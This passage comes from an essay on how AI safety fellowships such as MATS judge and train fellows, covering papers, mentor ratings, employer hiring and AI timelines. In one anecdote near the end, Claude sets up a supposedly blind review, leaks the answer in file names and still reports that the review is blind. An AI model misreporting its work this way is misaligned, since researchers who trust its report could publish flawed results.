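People have made a similar complaint about MATS. In summer 2023, a third of its final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of model behaviour, and a fifth tried to explain models' internal workings. One critic saw signs of Goodhart's law and thought the ideal shares might be half that or less. MATS staff replied that they mainly supported research on current kinds of AI system, that such projects get frequent feedback from experiments, and that the cohort also included more speculative work. They acknowledged that funders' preferences had influenced their choice of mentors.

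The share of projects in each area can't settle this dispute, because people disagree about the right mix. Fellows may choose to work on evaluations because they are easy to publish, popular with funders, or useful.

### Judging people instead

If papers are a flawed measure, programmes could ask experienced researchers which fellows are most promising. Chan published an anonymous senior researcher's data on how well this works. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met who were already motivated by AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed when they met and seemed now.

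On a 10-point scale, the average change was just 0.05, so the researcher's first impressions weren't too generous or too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, and most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, the ratings of nearly half of these people changed by more than a point. The two who looked best in the end had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

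The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, which could have made them look more or less accurate than they were. They were also first impressions from meetings. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months should judge them better, though it is still hard. Beth Barnes, who led the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan she often felt very uncertain after long work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, but their performance depended partly on how much attention she had given them.

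People also misjudge themselves. Barnes spent most of a research internship stuck on what she thought was a deep problem with an algorithm. The problem was actually a bug she had introduced at the start, and she concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research.

Her story makes fit-testing harder to judge. Like SPAR's beginners, a fellow who rightly decides against research and leaves the field lowers the placement rate and adds no paper. That seems unfair to the programme, since three months there can save someone years in the wrong career. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a past participant defends the camp by saying that at worst people learn they dislike one kind of safety research. But a programme can't count every departure as a success, because some people leave for the reason Barnes nearly did. After a year or two, it could ask those who left whether they still agree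 with the decision.

### Can programmes use papers without chasing them?

The AI Safety Camp organiser suggested using papers only as part of a "sanity check" after each round. Staff wouldn't aim for papers, but they would worry if papers, grants and jobs became rarer in later rounds. This is a sensible use of a rough measure, but it works only if people act on bad results. Once funding depends on the check, staff also have a reason to aim for papers.

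The camp's own record shows how hard the check is to apply. A critic noticed that only two of the papers on its fundraising page were published after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. That looks like the kind of decline the organiser said would be concerning, although data on grants and jobs might not have shown the same decline.

The organiser pointed to about 50 outputs, including blog posts, and invited people to judge their quality. The critic lacked the time and expertise to read them all but assessed one post, assuming it had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team estimated 12 to 15. Reading the work is better than counting it, but outsiders can easily get context wrong, such as how long the work took.

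Programs can also give projects more time, as MATS does with its extension, which makes it less important for fellows to pick something they can finish in twelve weeks. In the 2024 extension, fellows valued the freedom, though some felt isolated and their mentors were less involved. About equal numbers fell short of their goals, met them and exceeded them. But an extension doesn't remove the pressure to publish. Fellows also had to compete for places, so an ambitious project still had to look promising early on.

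In a debate about the Anthropic Fellows Program, a critic argued that two papers from one round weren't really about AI safety. One showed that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer, and the other introduced a way to train models without human labels. A defender replied that research is hit-or-miss and often ends up somewhere unexpected, so fellows who spend months on a project and find something interesting but off-topic should publish it rather than leave with nothing to show.

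The defender is right that the fellows should publish, since by that point they have already done the work and hiding it would help nobody. But that is a poor reason to count the paper as a success for AI safety. If a few hits provide most of the value, counting subliminal learning and a minor off-topic result as one paper each misses most of what matters. The critic also fairly points out that applicants should know before they join a safety programme that their project may turn out to be about something else.

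## What do mentors and employers want from fellows?

Programmes set the rules, but mentors decide most of what a fellow does from week to week, and employers decide whether the fellowship leads to a job. Mentors disagree about how fellows should divide their time between experiments and thinking. Employers seem to agree more, and a paper isn't the evidence they trust most.

### Skill at research or concern about the risk?

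In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations. In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed about the quality of MATS fellows. Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its standards in every round for four years. Habryka thought the typical fellow had obviously got worse, and said that half the people finishing a recent round "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

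Kidd replied that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding test scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. Habryka wasn't persuaded, arguing that a programme that leads to prestigious, well-paid jobs will attract more people who mainly want those jobs, so its acceptance rate will fall whether or not its fellows are getting better. He also suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because newer mentors were looking for machine learning skill, and asked whether Kidd had each mentor's ratings over time. Those would be a useful check, since a change in mentors can't explain a rise in one mentor's ratings.

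Kidd largely accepted this explanation. He said more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, and called this "a feature, not a bug". According to him, most of the technical mentors Habryka admires also put research ability first and think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he was more worried about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the danger.

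This worry matters most for programmes that aim to develop researchers, because the value of a better researcher depends on what they work on next, while a good safety paper is useful whatever its author does next. Another commenter, who helped at recruiting workshops in 2018–2020, said the workshops' clearest effect on anyone was that a participant left an unrelated job to make OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on making models more capable at frontier companies.

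Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS thought the quality of fellows had fallen slightly. The fourth round had more people who impressed them, but also more who were "very incompetent". If that's typical, the average fellow may have improved, as Kidd believes, while the number of exceptional ones has fallen. The same person thought most fellows in the eighth round were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have considered it.

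MATS has tried to teach fellows the wider context. In winter 2023–24 it replaced a course on alignment with discussions of AI strategy, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Kidd says strategy workshops and reading groups have generally attracted less interest than talks by researchers. One commenter suggested that fellows are too busy competing for extension funding. Kidd answered that 75% of fellows in the latest round had received an extension, so the pressure might not be that strong now.

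### Three months to think

A MATS mentor in the same discussion had a different complaint, that a large majority of the projects at the latest poster session looked "shallow". The mentor admitted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but said few projects seemed to be heading toward it. They compared this with their own 2017 internship, when they basically sat and thought about AI safety for three months. It produced some blog posts and nothing very legible, but they believe it led them to think more deeply afterwards.

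The mentor explained that legible projects help fellows' careers most, even when their mentors want them to think carefully. So for their next group, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling pressure to produce something. This is a sensible way for one mentor to avoid the problem, but the incentive remains, because a fellow who spends three months thinking still has to compete for jobs with people who spent that time writing papers.

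Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, runs a similar group at MATS. According to his MATS page, *Richard Ngo*, fellows have a lot of freedom, provided they aim at "a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting". He requires no qualifications and looks for clear and curious thinking. He is keen on people who have written great blog posts or done creative projects, so past work still helps an applicant.

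One of Ngo's fellows in winter 2026 wrote *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, which treats a person's successive selves as players in a game. Each self chooses the best action given what it expects later selves to do. In one example, all the selves stick to a poor routine because each expects its successors to punish any departure forever. They would all do better by cooperating, but no single self gains by changing course. The fellow conjectures that a shared identity, such as seeing oneself as a recovering alcoholic, can replace these calculations and let the selves trust each other.

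The post doesn't prove the conjecture, and its author lists what the model still lacks, including a better account of what each self believes about the others. A fellow who had to submit a paper after twelve weeks might have picked something easier to finish. But it isn't clear yet whether the idea will lead anywhere, which makes this kind of fellowship hard to judge. Even the mentor who praised their own internship struggled to say how much credit it deserved.

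Ngo's fellows still produced some legible output. MATS (2026) reports that all 87 fellows in that round contributed to the closing poster session, and the work on self-distrusting agents was among the posters. This seems a reasonable compromise, because outsiders can see what a fellow has been thinking about and the fellow doesn't have to choose a topic that reviewers will like.

Other mentors set aside part of the programme for exploration. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic had their winter 2026 fellows spend about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments to find a project worth doing. One of those fellows believed most other teams spent two weeks or less on this.

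### Neel Nanda teaches research through a paper

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He says his core goal as a MATS mentor is to teach people to do great research of this kind, and that publishing is a bonus. But he also advertises for people who want him to supervise them as they write a paper. In the round that began in September 2025, his programme had four stages:

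1. **Application task.** Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. They could take two more hours to write a summary.
2. **Preparation.** About 32 people joined a paid online programme. For the first three weeks they studied part-time, read papers and tried projects lasting a few days.
3. **Sprint.** They spent the next two weeks doing full-time research in pairs.
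4. **Research phase.** Nanda chose about eight people, largely on the strength of their sprints, for twelve weeks in person. Each pair wrote a paper and met him for an hour and a half a week.

Fellows often stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second. Nanda again planned five weeks of preparation and sprint for about 32 people in the following round, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

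By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. He had supervised more than 30 MATS papers, though many of those hadn't yet finished peer review, and counted 15 papers at top conferences. He has now worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. Nanda says almost all his recent fellows, who work in pairs, have been joint first author of a conference paper.

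Nanda explains how writing a paper can also be training. Research taste takes a long time to learn because feedback on research choices is slow and unclear, but an experienced supervisor may need only a few minutes to see that an experiment can't rule out a boring explanation. Nanda therefore guides fellows' research choices while they do the daily work, and they develop their own taste by watching him apply his to their problem. However, the finished paper doesn't show whether the fellow could have chosen the question or designed the experiments alone.

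His fellows' success also owes a lot to selection, since he has seen each of them do two weeks of full-time research before the final stage. But he doesn't only pick people who already publish. In summer 2025, five of his eight fellows had little experience with interpretability.

The earlier stages are useful for people who don't get through. In that same round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. In self-reports, the median participant rated the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful. The application task also lets people test their fit for research without much commitment. Some rejected applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to go into research.

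### Why employers trust people who have worked with a fellow

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders, and mostly discussed technical work. John Teichman, who did all the interviews and wrote the 2026 report, describes it as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS has an interest in the finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring. But it also advertises its alumni's publications, so it had less reason to find that employers value other things more than publications.

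Employers said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person directly or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and they found this more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. They prefer this evidence because supervisors are scarce. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations look for people who need very little of it. Hiring the wrong person takes up the time of senior researchers, whom organisations can least spare. A former mentor knows who had the ideas and how often the fellow got stuck and needed help, which a team's finished paper doesn't show.

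Some fellows have drawn the same conclusion. One who joined MATS in early 2026 with no formal research experience advised others with a similar background not to apply for jobs during the main twelve weeks. The fellow thought working on the project to earn a good reference from the mentor was far more valuable.

Endorsements also have drawbacks, because they favour people who have already found a well-known mentor and depend on that mentor's judgement. Chan's data suggest that even senior researchers' first impressions of junior people are unreliable. Some employers suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They complained that academic references are useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Mentors would also be tempted to overpraise their fellows once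 jobs depended on their evaluations. Programmes could reduce this problem by showing employers how each mentor had rated earlier fellows, so that employers could tell whether a 9 out of 10 was unusual for that mentor.

Employers also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Yet some of them wanted four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but yield less research. These requests are compatible if the shorter trials are meant to test whether someone can work well in a particular team, rather than whether they are independent. Four weeks may be enough for that, and Nanda's sprint does it in two.

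Employers hiring for policy jobs cared most about experience of how government works. They thought fellows would learn more in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank than from a policy project done in isolation. Requiring a paper from every governance fellow would therefore train many of them for the wrong job.

### Finding more supervisors

If supervisors are the bottleneck, a fellow who becomes a good mentor may be worth more than one who writes several good papers. In their 2025 exchange, Kidd reminded Nanda that when MATS first approached him, he had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers. A programme that chose mentors by their publications might have passed him over. Nanda is an exceptional case, and Kidd picked him with hindsight, so his example doesn't show that inexperienced mentors usually turn out well.

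Kidd also reports that applications to mentor at MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year, while applications to be a fellow are growing 1.8-fold. MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, so the mentor shortage seems to be a lack of people it considers good enough, rather than a lack of volunteers.

Those judgements also shape what fellows learn, because a programme that defers to senior researchers will tend to produce fellows who are good at whatever those researchers already value. One critic accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment in favour of people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the decision. The critic later called the accusation a bit cruel and praised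 MATS as the best-run organisation they had seen, but still thought Kidd shouldn't leave such choices to committees.

### When AI can do more of the research

AI makes a paper weaker evidence of what its author can do. If a model wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text, the fellow may have contributed an excellent question or almost nothing, so employers will have more reason to ask a mentor what the fellow did. Nanda encourages applicants to use language models, because he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would normally use, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI text. This is better than a ban, which would test a way of working that few researchers still use.

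The organisations MATS interviewed expected AI to make good judgement more valuable. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while beginners often accept it and build something that others must rewrite. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's ideas to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations wanted such people now, but expected researchers who can open up new lines of work to become more valuable within two years. Kidd likewise thinks mentors may care more about strategy again as AI takes over execution.

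The early 2026 MATS fellow gave an example of an error that good judgement can catch. They asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up a blind review in which other AI agents would read some data and guess what behaviour it displayed. Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name, which gave away the answer, and then reported that the review was blind. A fellow who didn't understand why blinding matters could easily have put the result in a paper.

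But AI may also get better at research taste, so it would be risky to design a fellowship on the assumption that AI will do the experiments while humans supply the taste.

Taste also covers more than one skill, and AI could master some well before others. Nanda includes both designing a clean experiment and choosing a good problem. Even if AI designed better experiments than people, fellows might still need to decide which safety problems matter and whether to trust an AI system's answers to them. These are closer to the skills Habryka thought MATS was neglecting. Humans might not stay better at such judgments for long either, but AI systems could be misaligned, so it would be unwise to leave all the checking of their work to them.

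AI could also make it easier to develop research taste. If fellows learn slowly because they get little feedback, a fellow who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take should learn faster, provided they think about why the bad ones failed. Faster experiments would also leave more of the twelve weeks for thinking, even in a programme that requires a paper.

### How much time is left?

The benefits of training come over years, so its value depends on how long human researchers remain useful. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A fellow who starts in January 2027 might then have less than a year to use what they learn.

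The choice between producing a paper and training a fellow can depend on how long human researchers remain useful. Suppose a fellowship can either produce a paper worth 6 months of an experienced researcher's work, or produce no paper but train the fellow to contribute the equivalent of an extra 3 months of such work every year, starting a year later. If human researchers remain useful for *T* years, and *T* is at least 1, the training is worth 3(*T* − 1) months, which is more than the paper only if *T* is more than 3.

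Because nobody knows *T*, training can be the better choice even though the forecast seems to favour the paper. If *T* is equally likely to be one year or eight, training is worth an average of 10.5 months (nothing in the short case and 21 months in the long one), compared with 6 for the paper. With these numbers, training is better unless the short case is more than about 71% likely.

This calculation treats work as equally important in both cases, which someone worried about short timelines would dispute. If powerful AI arrives within a year, safety research done before then could matter far more than research done when there is more time. In the example with even odds, the paper becomes the better choice if it is worth more than 2.5 times as much in the short case as in the long one. That seems plausible for a paper that changes how a company tests its next model, but most fellows' papers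 won't do that.

Short timelines also reduce the value of many papers. If AI can soon do the same study in an afternoon, a fellow's paper gives the field its results only a little earlier. Fellows who expect this should choose work that somebody can use right away, such as a test an AI company will run before its next release, over a paper that spends months in peer review. The forecast of short timelines also depends on no major slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would give fellows more years to use their training, and governments would need people who understand AI well enough to make the slowdown work.
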